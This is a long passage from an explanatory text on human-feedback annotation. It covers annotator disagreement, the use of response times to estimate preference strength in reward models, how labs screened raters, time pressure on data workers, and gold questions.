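So far, we have assumed that each item has one right label. Many researchers now reject this assumption, especially for judgments such as whether a comment is offensive. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that people still disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even as researchers collect more ratings, and that noise alone can't explain the disagreement. If an item is ambiguous, using only the majority label throws away useful information.

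*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes CrowdTruth, a method that keeps minority answers. In one example, ten workers describe a sound. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". A majority vote keeps only "animal". CrowdTruth instead scores each description by dividing its number of votes by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts. "Animal" scores 0.79, "dog barking" 0.47 and "walking" 0.31, so the more specific "dog barking" is kept, with a lower score than "animal".

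CrowdTruth doesn't treat all disagreement as valuable. Before calculating the final scores, Dumitrache and colleagues remove workers who consistently disagree with the others. They flag workers whose agreement is more than one standard deviation from the average, and check a sample by hand. If agreement follows a bell curve, about 16% of workers will fall that far below the average even when everyone is careful, so without the manual check the filter could remove the skilled worker in the photo example.

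Choosing "none of these" is often the quickest way to finish an item, so the method also requires workers who choose it to explain why. Writing the explanation takes time, which gives workers less reason to choose that answer out of haste.

Disagreement is common in human-feedback datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people score both answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several:

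| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, such as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about what the AI can do | 4% | 4% |
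| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One request was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers had 356 and 53 words, and reasonable people can prefer either. But when researchers trained reward models on such data, the models often scored one answer clearly above the other even where people were split.

This is good evidence that many disagreements have sensible explanations, but it doesn't measure carelessness. The researchers inferred the causes from the requests and answers, and none of their ten categories covers an annotator who wasn't paying attention. If a careless person answered the necklace question at random, the difference in length would still look like the cause. "Errors" in the table refers to faults in the chatbots' answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) overstates the evidence when it reports that fewer than 25% of these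 disagreements come from pure annotation error.

Even a little carelessness produces a lot of disagreement. Suppose four people would all prefer the same answer in every pair, but each clicks at random 10% of the time. At least one will disagree with the others on about 19% of the pairs. A developer who treated all of these disagreements as differences in taste would be training on random clicks.

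Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate real disagreement from junk answers. Their model assumes that each group of people, such as an age group, has its own true label for every item, and that each person sometimes gives a junk answer instead. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore still count as reliable.

NUTMEG was tested on 500 simulated items with five labels each. The labels came from 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the groups differed on more items, the Dawid–Skene model and four other methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

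The simulated annotators behaved much as NUTMEG assumes, so this was a favourable test. The model also requires each annotator's group as an input, and it treats disagreement within a group as error. That protects a minority with different values, but not a lone expert whose own group shares the majority's mistake. A requester still needs outside evidence, such as gold labels on the disputed items, to recognise that expert.

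## Response time as a training signal for reward models

A worker's choice between two chatbot answers shows which one they prefer, but not by how much. Some researchers try to estimate the strength of the preference from response time, treating a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. A buyer checking label quality may treat the same quick choice as a sign of carelessness. The drift-diffusion model allows for both explanations, since a worker can decide quickly because a strong preference produces a high drift (the rate at which evidence builds up) or because haste lowers the barrier (the amount of evidence needed to decide).

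The strength of a preference matters when an AI system has to choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally disastrous and one that is reliably mediocre. *ResponseRank* points out that knowing the order of the outcomes isn't enough to make that choice well. Strength also helps predict new comparisons. If people strongly prefer answer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared those two.

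### What choices alone show about strength

The usual formula for training reward models is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It uses choices but not response times. When nearly everyone chooses the same answer, the choices contain very little information about the size of the gap.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives formulas for how precisely rewards can be estimated with and without response times. The table applies them to the simplest case, in which many people with the same preferences and a barrier of 1 judge one pair. The last two columns show how many judgments it takes to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1.

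| Reward difference | Share choosing answer A | Mean decision time | Judgments needed, choices only | Judgments needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 75,000 | 400 |

When the difference increases from 3 to 4, the share of people choosing A barely changes, but the mean response time falls by a quarter. Response times add the most information to the choices when nearly everyone agrees, and none when people are indifferent.

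*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop that recommends products one at a time. Customers skip almost everything, so the shop can't tell from their choices which products they nearly bought and which they hated. A customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying than one who skips right away.

A reward model trained only on choices still learns something about how strong preferences are, because it generalises from one pair to another. In a simulation for *ResponseRank*, a Bradley–Terry model trained on only one choice per pair learned reward gaps whose sizes had a correlation of 0.50 with the true sizes.

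### Dividing the mean choice by the mean time

The drift-diffusion formulas suggest a simple way to combine the two signals. Let *v* be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, and code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If *P* is the probability of choosing A, the mean choice is *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1. Since *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)),

mean choice = tanh(*av*).

The mean decision time is (*a* / *v*) · tanh(*av*). Dividing the first by the second cancels the tanh:

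mean choice / mean time = *v* / *a*.

This is like dividing distance by time to get speed, because the average distance the evidence travels towards A is *a* times the mean choice.

The ratio of mean choice to mean decision time is useful because it is proportional to the reward difference, whereas the mean choice flattens out near 1. Suppose everyone prefers the first answer in each of two pairs, so the mean choice is 1 for both. If the mean decision time is 5 seconds for one pair and 10 for the other, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.1, so the preference is twice as strong in the 5-second pair.

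*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses this to estimate preferences with ordinary linear regression. If an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its length and its number of errors, then the ratio is a weighted sum of the differences in those features. The method calculates the ratio for each pair and finds the weights that fit best. The barrier *a* can stay unknown, because dividing every reward by it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. In simulations based on three real datasets, an algorithm that used both choices and response times made fewer mistakes about which option a person liked best than one that used only choices.

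The ratio is misleading if the recorded times include anything besides the decision. If 5 seconds of reading and clicking remain in both times in the example, the ratios become 1/10 and 1/15, and the first preference looks only 1.5 times as strong as the second.

Differences in caution also distort the ratio. Two workers with the same preference, *v* = 1, but with barriers of 1 and 0.5 have ratios of 1 and 2, so the less cautious worker appears to have a preference twice as strong.

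The method also needs many judgments of the same pair, because it divides the average choice by the average response time. Dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging would overstate preference strength, since a few very short times produce very large ratios. Human-feedback datasets rarely have more than a few judgments per pair.

### Learning from one judgment per pair

Sawarni and colleagues designed a method that needs only one choice and one time for each pair. For a barrier of 1, it works as follows:

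1. Train a draft reward model on the choices alone.
2. Train a second model to predict the mean decision time for each pair.
3. Train the final reward model to minimise the average of

(choice − (time − predicted time) × draft reward difference − predicted time × final reward difference)².

The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted times. Without it, step 3 would find the reward difference that turns the predicted time into the observed choices, and those errors would pass directly into the rewards. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the draft model estimates 0.8, and the true mean time is 10% longer than predicted. The uncorrected method would give 1.10. The corrected method multiplies the two errors, 10% × 0.2, so it would give 1.02. If either preliminary model is exactly right, the other one's errors don't affect the average result.

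The main theoretical result of Sawarni and colleagues is that, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error when response times are included grows only polynomially. The table above shows the same contrast for a single pair. As the reward difference rises from 1 to 4, the number of judgments needed grows about 300-fold with choices alone but only triples when response times are included.

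Exponential growth is the worst case, though. Most datasets contain some close calls, which are very informative about preferences even without response times. For example, suppose the reward depends on one feature and the pairs differ on it by amounts spread evenly around zero. Once rewards are large, doubling them all multiplies the variance of the choice-only estimate by about eight, because fewer pairs are close. With response times, the variance slightly more than doubles. Response times still help a great deal, but neither error grows exponentially.

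The researchers tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that AI systems generated from text prompts. They treated the scores of an existing program, PickScore, as people's true preferences, simulated choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, and trained a reward model to recover the scores. The corrected method had a lower error than the uncorrected one or a choice-only model, and picking the image it scored higher lost less reward.

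The pictures and prompts were real, but none of the response times came from people. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with a complex reward model when response times follow the theory exactly, but not whether people's times do follow it.

In another simulation, with 2,000 pairs and a barrier of 0.5, the mean squared error was 13.1 for choices alone, 10.3 for the uncorrected method and 9.3 for the corrected one. The average reward lost by picking the wrong option was 0.298, 0.254 and 0.254, respectively. Using response times improved the decisions, but the correction improved only the estimates of strength.

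Sawarni and colleagues assume the researcher knows how long people spend reading and clicking, and argue that a small error in this time has only a second-order effect on the rewards. This seems too optimistic. If a researcher subtracts 5 seconds too little from every time, both the recorded and the predicted times are 5 seconds too long. The error cancels in the middle term, which uses the difference between them, but not in the last term, which uses the predicted time. A pair with a true decision time of 5 seconds would get half its true reward difference, as it would with the simple ratio.

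### Annotators with different preferences

Suppose 40% of annotators strongly prefer answer A, with a reward difference of 3, and 60% mildly prefer answer B, with a difference of 1 in the other direction. The average difference is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in favour of A. But with a barrier of 1, annotators choose A only about 47% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on all these choices would score B slightly higher.

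If annotators are anonymous and each makes only one choice, their average preference can't be determined from choices alone, however many are collected. Echenique and colleagues prove that it can be determined with response times as well, provided everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same barrier. Their method codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. They derive the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every mix of preferences. With a barrier of 1, the weight is 9 for a choice made after 0.1 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units, and about 0.16 after a full unit. In the example, the people who care most about A tend to answer fastest, so their choices count for more.

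The method also estimates the barrier, mainly from the quickest answers. Evidence takes time to move from 0 to a barrier, so fewer very quick answers imply a higher barrier.

Careless workers could do a lot of damage because the method gives its largest weights to the fast choices that a minimum-time rule would throw out. Someone who clicks at random in 0.1 units adds nine times as much noise as someone who takes 0.5. Someone who always clicks the longer answer that quickly would pull the average strongly towards long answers. Fast clicks would also make the barrier look lower than it is. Filtering them out first would only partly solve the problem, because it would also remove people with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

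In simulations where the assumptions held, the error of the estimate using response times kept shrinking as the researchers added data, while the choice-only error levelled off. They also tested the method on 13,793 choices from 98 people, each between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They used up to 5,000 of these choices, without information about who made each one, to estimate the average of the participants' individual preferences. The preference had two parts, one for the amount and one for the delay, so the researchers could treat it as a direction on a plane. The estimate using response times was about 4° away from the target, compared with about 6.5° for choices alone. Response times therefore improved the estimate on real human data, but the choice-only estimate was already close.

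Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to solve a different problem with mixed preferences, predicting the choices of a new kind of person without retraining. They give a model a few of the person's past choices as examples, and the model predicts the next one. Language models can often pick up a task from examples this way, which is called *in-context learning*.

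A very simple model of this type, which summarises the examples as an average and then applies a fixed linear rule, provably makes lasting errors when it receives only choices. The mean choice flattens out for strong preferences, so no fixed linear rule can decode the average correctly for every possible person. If the model instead receives choices divided by response times, averaged over many people of the same type, the summary is proportional to their preferences and one rule works for everybody.

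Sun and colleagues say that even expressive models cannot adapt from choices alone, but their proof covers only a single linear layer. With enough varied choices from one person, ordinary logistic regression can recover the preferences that determine them, so the obstacle is the linear rule rather than a lack of information in the choices.

Their experiments, which also used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave these accuracies:

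| Data and model | Familiar types, choices only | Familiar types, with times | New types, choices only | New types, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear model | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 with 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, response times made predictions much better for new types of people but worse for familiar types. A developer who expects new annotators to resemble the old ones might therefore be better off not using response times.

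The food choices came from a laboratory experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks. Response times helped with both groups, although with only four examples the gain for new people was just 2.4 percentage points. The participants had rated every food beforehand and the model received those ratings, so it had to learn only how a person combined them. That is much easier than judging two unfamiliar pieces of text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to collect reliably in practice.

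### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions about time. It doesn't try to convert seconds into reward, and assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. Training has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, so that a naturally slow person competes only with themselves. The groups can also take account of other things that affect time, such as the length of the text.
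2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as likely as possible.

For step 4, the method uses a standard formula for the probability of a ranking. The chance that a comparison comes first is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over everything in the ranking, where *s* is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The same rule then picks second place from whatever remains, and so on. With one fast comparison and one slow one, the probability of the observed ranking is

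[exp(*s*_fast) / (exp(*s*_fast) + exp(*s*_slow) + 1)] × [exp(*s*_slow) / (exp(*s*_slow) + 1)].

The 1s come from the imaginary comparison, because exp(0) = 1. If the model assigns a reward difference of 1 to the fast choice and 2 to the slow one, the observed ranking has a probability of 22%. Swapping them raises the probability to 49%, so training pushes the model in that direction. The imaginary comparison keeps both differences positive, so the model still has to predict the choices themselves. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

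The method needs only one judgment per pair. Adding a constant reading time, such as 5 seconds, to every comparison leaves the ranking unchanged, but extra time that varies from one comparison to the next can distort it.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and times from five groups that worked at different speeds. With 50 comparisons for training, these were the accuracies on new comparisons:

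| How the researchers simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | Ranking by time | Ranking by shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Random choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

Ranking by response time helped in all three simulations, but by only 1.4 percentage points with the drift-diffusion model, which has the best support from psychology. In that model, times vary so much between decisions that their link to preference strength is hard to detect. Shuffled times hurt much more than real ones helped, so a developer who uses uninformative times could end up with a worse reward model than one who ignores time.

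### The test on MultiPref

Echenique and colleagues write that standard datasets for training AI assistants do not yet record response times. MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each, does record them, so *ResponseRank* could test its method on times from real annotation work.

They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For each comparison, they picked one of the four judgments at random as the label, as if they had paid for only one, and left out ties. They repeated the training 30 times with different samples. They ranked the comparisons by response time and by three other signals: random numbers, the annotator's own statement that the preference was slight or clear, and agreement among the four annotators. The agreement score counted a slight preference as half a clear one.

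The main test was RewardBench 2, a set of problems for reward models in areas such as safety and mathematics:

| Signal for ranking the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |

Ranking by time was 5.4 points worse than ignoring time and no better than ranking at random. Using agreement instead gained 3.0 points. Using stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414).

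On held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself, the response times probably contributed nothing. Ranking by time reached 72.4% accuracy, against 70.9% for Bradley–Terry, but random rankings reached 72.2%. The researchers suggest that ranking of any kind reduces overfitting. A Bradley–Terry model that went through the training data twice instead of three times did better than all three, at 74.2%.

Agreement's success shows that the method can work on real text when the signal is good. The researchers also report that agreement matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each agreement score needs four judgments, while the Bradley–Terry model used one per comparison. Collecting four judgments on 70% of the comparisons would cost 2.8 times as much as collecting one on all of them.

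### Why the times failed

*ResponseRank* suggests that the extra questions in MultiPref caused the problem. Annotators also had to say how strong their preference was, judge which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and give reasons. The recorded time covered all of this, so it may be a poor measure of how quickly they made the overall choice.

This is plausible, but the researchers had no version of the data without the extra questions to test it on. Their analysis also suggests that response times reflect reading. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators, and −0.05 when the researchers compared texts of similar length. If time and agreement both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.08 means that the faster of two comparisons by the same person has the higher agreement about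 53% of the time, so ranking comparisons by time is nearly the same as ranking them at random.

People may decide faster when they have strong preferences outside the laboratory too, even if recorded times correlate only weakly with preference strength. Suppose decision times in MultiPref have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the time spent on reading and extra questions has a standard deviation of 60 seconds. Even if decision time were a perfect measure of preference strength, the correlation between recorded time and strength would be only −5 / √(5² + 60²), or about −0.08. These standard deviations are invented, but they show how easily a long task could hide a real effect.

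Some strong preferences also take a long time to form. An annotator may spend three minutes checking a claim, find that it is false, and then firmly prefer the other answer. The basic drift-diffusion model can't describe this because it assumes constant drift. Measuring time more accurately wouldn't help, since the checking is part of the decision.

Careless annotators may have contributed too. When the researchers ranked all the comparisons together instead of separating them by annotator, accuracy on the MultiPref test fell below that of random rankings. One explanation they offer is that consistently fast annotators gave worse labels, which the method treated as the strongest preferences. Grouping by annotator removes these differences between people, but it doesn't correct for occasional careless labels from a usually careful annotator. Grouping also changed the results only slightly,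 so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Laboratory times and annotation logs

The evidence for using response times comes from simulations and from laboratory choices about things like food and money. The simulations show that the mathematics works when the assumptions hold. The laboratory results are more persuasive because the response times came from people, but those tasks suit the theory unusually well. Participants had very little to read and answered one simple question at a time, so deciding probably took up much of the recorded time.

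Comparing chatbot answers can mean reading hundreds of words, and paid annotators may have a reason to hurry. The test on MultiPref, the only one here that used real annotation logs, showed no benefit. One dataset with an awkward set of extra questions isn't enough to reject the idea, but developers currently have little reason to train reward models on the response times they already have.

In a fairer test, researchers would ask for the overall choice first and record the time of that click before showing any other question. They would also record when the annotator reached the end of each answer, to separate most of the reading from the final decision. They should give some pairs to many annotators to check directly whether quick choices come from pairs on which a large majority agrees. The comparison with random rankings is essential, because on MultiPref's own test a useless signal appeared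 to beat Bradley–Terry.

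## Selecting annotators and labels for human-feedback datasets

A developer who ignores response times can still end up with a reward model that mostly reflects the judgment of fast raters. If two raters each work for an hour, and one spends 5 minutes on each comparison while the other spends 15, the faster one supplies 12 of their 16 comparisons. Ordinary training gives every comparison the same weight, so the faster rater has three times as much influence. The developer also changes each rater's share of the data by deciding whom to admit, how to pay them and which labels to drop.

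### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI bought comparisons from Scale AI and supplied about 100 examples to show what it wanted. Many pairs had no clear right answer, especially when the two texts were similar. The researchers noted that low agreement made it harder for Scale to control quality.

OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), measured how often workers agreed with the researchers. Agreement averaged 73%, weighted by the number of labels each worker produced. OpenAI also tried leaving out the workers with lower agreement, but found that it did not help.

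Taking the most common label from three workers raised agreement with the researchers slightly, from 72% to 77%. If the workers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. Workers therefore probably shared some of these disagreements, or disagreed on close calls where extra votes make little difference.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked AI responses, and researchers checked how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75%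 agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but it made the final choice subjectively and did not include speed or volume among its criteria.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and kept their work out of the training data. These workers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, so this isn't good evidence that screening lowered agreement. The screening test measured agreement with the researchers, so workers who pass it won't necessarily agree more with each other.

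The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a contractor who misread one prompt could get dozens of comparisons wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI therefore kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged over them, which gave a ranking of nine the same weight as a ranking of four. A worker's volume in such a project is also better measured in rankings than in pairs, because one misreading can affect every pair in a ranking.

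In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic judged its most prolific workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, guessing that people who wrote well would also be good judges of its responses. It did not filter workers by agreement. It later found that they agreed with its own researchers about 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. This doesn't show that the guess was wrong, since Anthropic did not compare these workers with worse writers.

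| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Summaries: workers with OpenAI researchers | 73% |
| Summaries: OpenAI researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT: screened workers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT: unscreened workers with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic: workers with Anthropic researchers | about 63% |

The tasks differed, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies' methods. But it shows that even researchers who knew exactly what they wanted disagreed on about a quarter of the summaries.

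Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk workers, whom it paid per task, produced data much more quickly and supplied about 80% of the total. Most of the data therefore came from people with a financial reason to hurry, although Anthropic had not set out to select for speed. Time per item also depended on how quickly the chatbot responded. When workers reported that some versions were slower, Anthropic raised the pay for those conversations.

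Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest possible preference. It didn't expect workers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. A slower worker who tried the links would have been right to disagree with the others.

Entrance tests have the same limits in more recent work. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well AI models follow instructions, recruited Prolific workers with a degree and an approval rate above 99%, and required them to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Of 50 people who received the test, 16 joined the project. Someone flipping a coin would pass about 1% of the time, so passing was good evidence that a worker was paying attention and not guessing, but the easy pairs couldn't show how workers would judge close calls. On the real comparisons, average agreement was only 67%, ranging from 59.5% to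 74.3% across types of instruction.

### Time limits and pay for AI raters

Data-work companies often agree on a pace with the client before work starts. *How Is Data Work for AI Counted*, published by the German political foundation FES, describes "average handling time" as one of the industry's most widely used metrics. It is the time a task should take, and it determines deadlines.

In September 2025, the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products for The Guardian, in an article reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). All ten had worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One said her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another described having to complete dozens of tasks a day,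 each within 10 minutes. A third said her managers had told her not to worry about time, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

Halving the time limit more than halves the time left for checking facts. Reading two 500-word responses at four words a second takes a little over 4 minutes, which leaves almost 26 minutes for everything else under a 30-minute limit but less than 11 under a 15-minute one. Raters can't cut their reading time much without skimming, so they are likely to cut fact-checking most.

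GlobalLogic paid these raters by the hour, starting at $16, so they didn't earn more by finishing early. But a time limit can turn an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate. At $16 an hour, the 30-minute limit caps pay at $8 per task, and the 15-minute limit caps it at $4.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common such limits are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Among those whose employer gave an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The groups recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so the survey probably attracted more people with complaints than a random sample would have. Workers'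 feelings about accuracy are also weaker evidence than gold labels, but the interviews and the survey describe the same kind of pressure.

Some systems reassign a task when the worker runs out of time. In *digital boss*, a blog post about his AI-training job, Salomons (2026) describes software that did this and calculated his performance from his times. He considered himself fast but still had to rush. Reassigning tasks this way can leave hasty workers with more of the hardest ones. Suppose that half the workers are careful, half are hasty, and the careful ones run out of time on half of their hard tasks. If each expired task goes to another worker at random, hasty workers supply two-thirds of the labels on hard tasks.

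Other companies pay by results. According to the Pulitzer Center, whose reporters tracked job postings from March to July 2025, Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task. One Mindrift worker saw the same few names getting most of the tasks, which would mean a few people produce most of the labels. Australia's ADM+S Centre reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after work has met a preset standard. Paying for accepted work makes fast, careless work less profitable, but workers lose pay when a checker rejects a valid minority opinion.

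A speed target also makes speed less informative. Suppose three raters naturally take 8, 14 and 22 minutes, and the slowest is the most careful. Under a 15-minute limit, they might take 8, 14 and 15. The company can no longer tell from their times which rater is unusually careful, and that rater has had to become less careful. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

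How much this harms a reward model depends on what raters do to save time. Suppose 60% of careful raters would choose the shorter of two answers. If time pressure makes everyone choose at random on a quarter of comparisons, the shorter answer still gets 57.5% of the votes, so the reward model learns the right preference but with a smaller reward difference. If raters instead all take the same shortcut and pick the longer answer on that quarter without reading, the shorter one gets only 45%, and the reward model learns the wrong preference.

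Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The limits on these raters may therefore have affected evaluation more than training. But a developer can use evaluations to choose which version of a model to release.

Agreement between raters may not reveal poor labels. When GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and one rater said that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other, and 65% to 80% of the time otherwise. Discussion can correct mistakes, but agreement reached this way isn't evidence that two people independently came to the same view.

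### What happens when a filter removes annotators

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points.

The 13 points are actually the gap between two groups. Annotators with below-average inconsistency, meaning below the median, gave ratings 13.19 points higher than the others. If a filter removes a share *f* of annotators, and those who stay rate prompts *d* points higher than those who leave, the overall mean rises by

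shift = *f* × *d*,

assuming everyone rates equally many prompts. Removing half the annotators would therefore raise the mean by about 6.6 points, and removing a tenth with the same gap would raise it by 1.3.

The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people to see how filtering changes majority votes. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority label flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. A control that removed a random half would have shown how many flips came from sampling alone. Small panels are unreliable on close calls. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, most members of a random panel of five will call it harmful only about 59% of the time.

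The definition of inconsistency is also debatable. The researchers sorted prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that the theme does little to predict the person's ratings. Random clicking would produce this ratio, but so could rating prompts by the user's apparent intent. For example, someone might give 10 to safety questions and 90 to requests for help with an attack, whatever the theme. If each theme contains a similar mix of the two, that person's ratio is about 1. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 20 to every prompt about privacy has a ratio near 0. The filter would keep this person, who judged by topic, and might remove the one who judged more carefully.

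The study has better evidence of unstable ratings from people who saw the same content more than once. In PRISM, another dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The exact percentage is uncertain because the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent and had only three such pairs. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't solve the problem by recruiting a particular type of person.

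The study did not filter by working time, so it does not establish what removing fast annotators would do. It does show that a filter can change a dataset's content if the trait it selects on is linked to people's answers. If annotators quickly click "harmless" but take longer when they find something wrong, dropping fast labels would make the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues had no gold labels to show whether the stricter ratings were better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

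### Gold questions and bonuses

Gold questions for preferences are hard to write. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains that the difficulty depends on why the developer is asking people. If workers are supposed to apply the developer's policy, the developer can write the gold labels. If they are supposed to judge facts, an expert can supply the labels. But if the developer wants to learn what the public thinks, marking an honest minority answer wrong would remove disagreement that the survey was meant to record.

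In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest that golden questions should be comparisons on which almost everyone would agree, and should look like the rest of the task. To find candidates, they choose the pairs for which an existing reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model matched human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried.

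A simple model shows why certainty matters. Suppose a worker pays attention on a share *η* of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If attentive people choose the gold answer with probability *p*, the worker matches it with probability

*ηp* + (1 − *η*) / 2.

On two-choice gold questions, which have known answers, attentive workers who are right only 50% of the time get the same score as careless workers who guess at random. For a worker who pays attention 80% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 60 gold questions if attentive workers are right 95% of the time, but about 2,400 if they are right 60% of the time.

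The researchers tested their realistic questions with 90 people on Prolific and compared them with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type of check, they compared accuracy on the remaining questions between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one. The gap was larger with the realistic questions. This supports using such questions to identify good workers, but it doesn't show that the questions made anyone work harder, because the researchers sorted people by their answers.

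Choosing gold questions with a reward model also risks preserving the model's faults. If the model confidently scores longer answers higher, it may select pairs that a careful worker will fail by preferring the shorter answer. The researchers suggest that experts review the candidates. The experts should see the two answers without the model's choice, so that it doesn't influence them.

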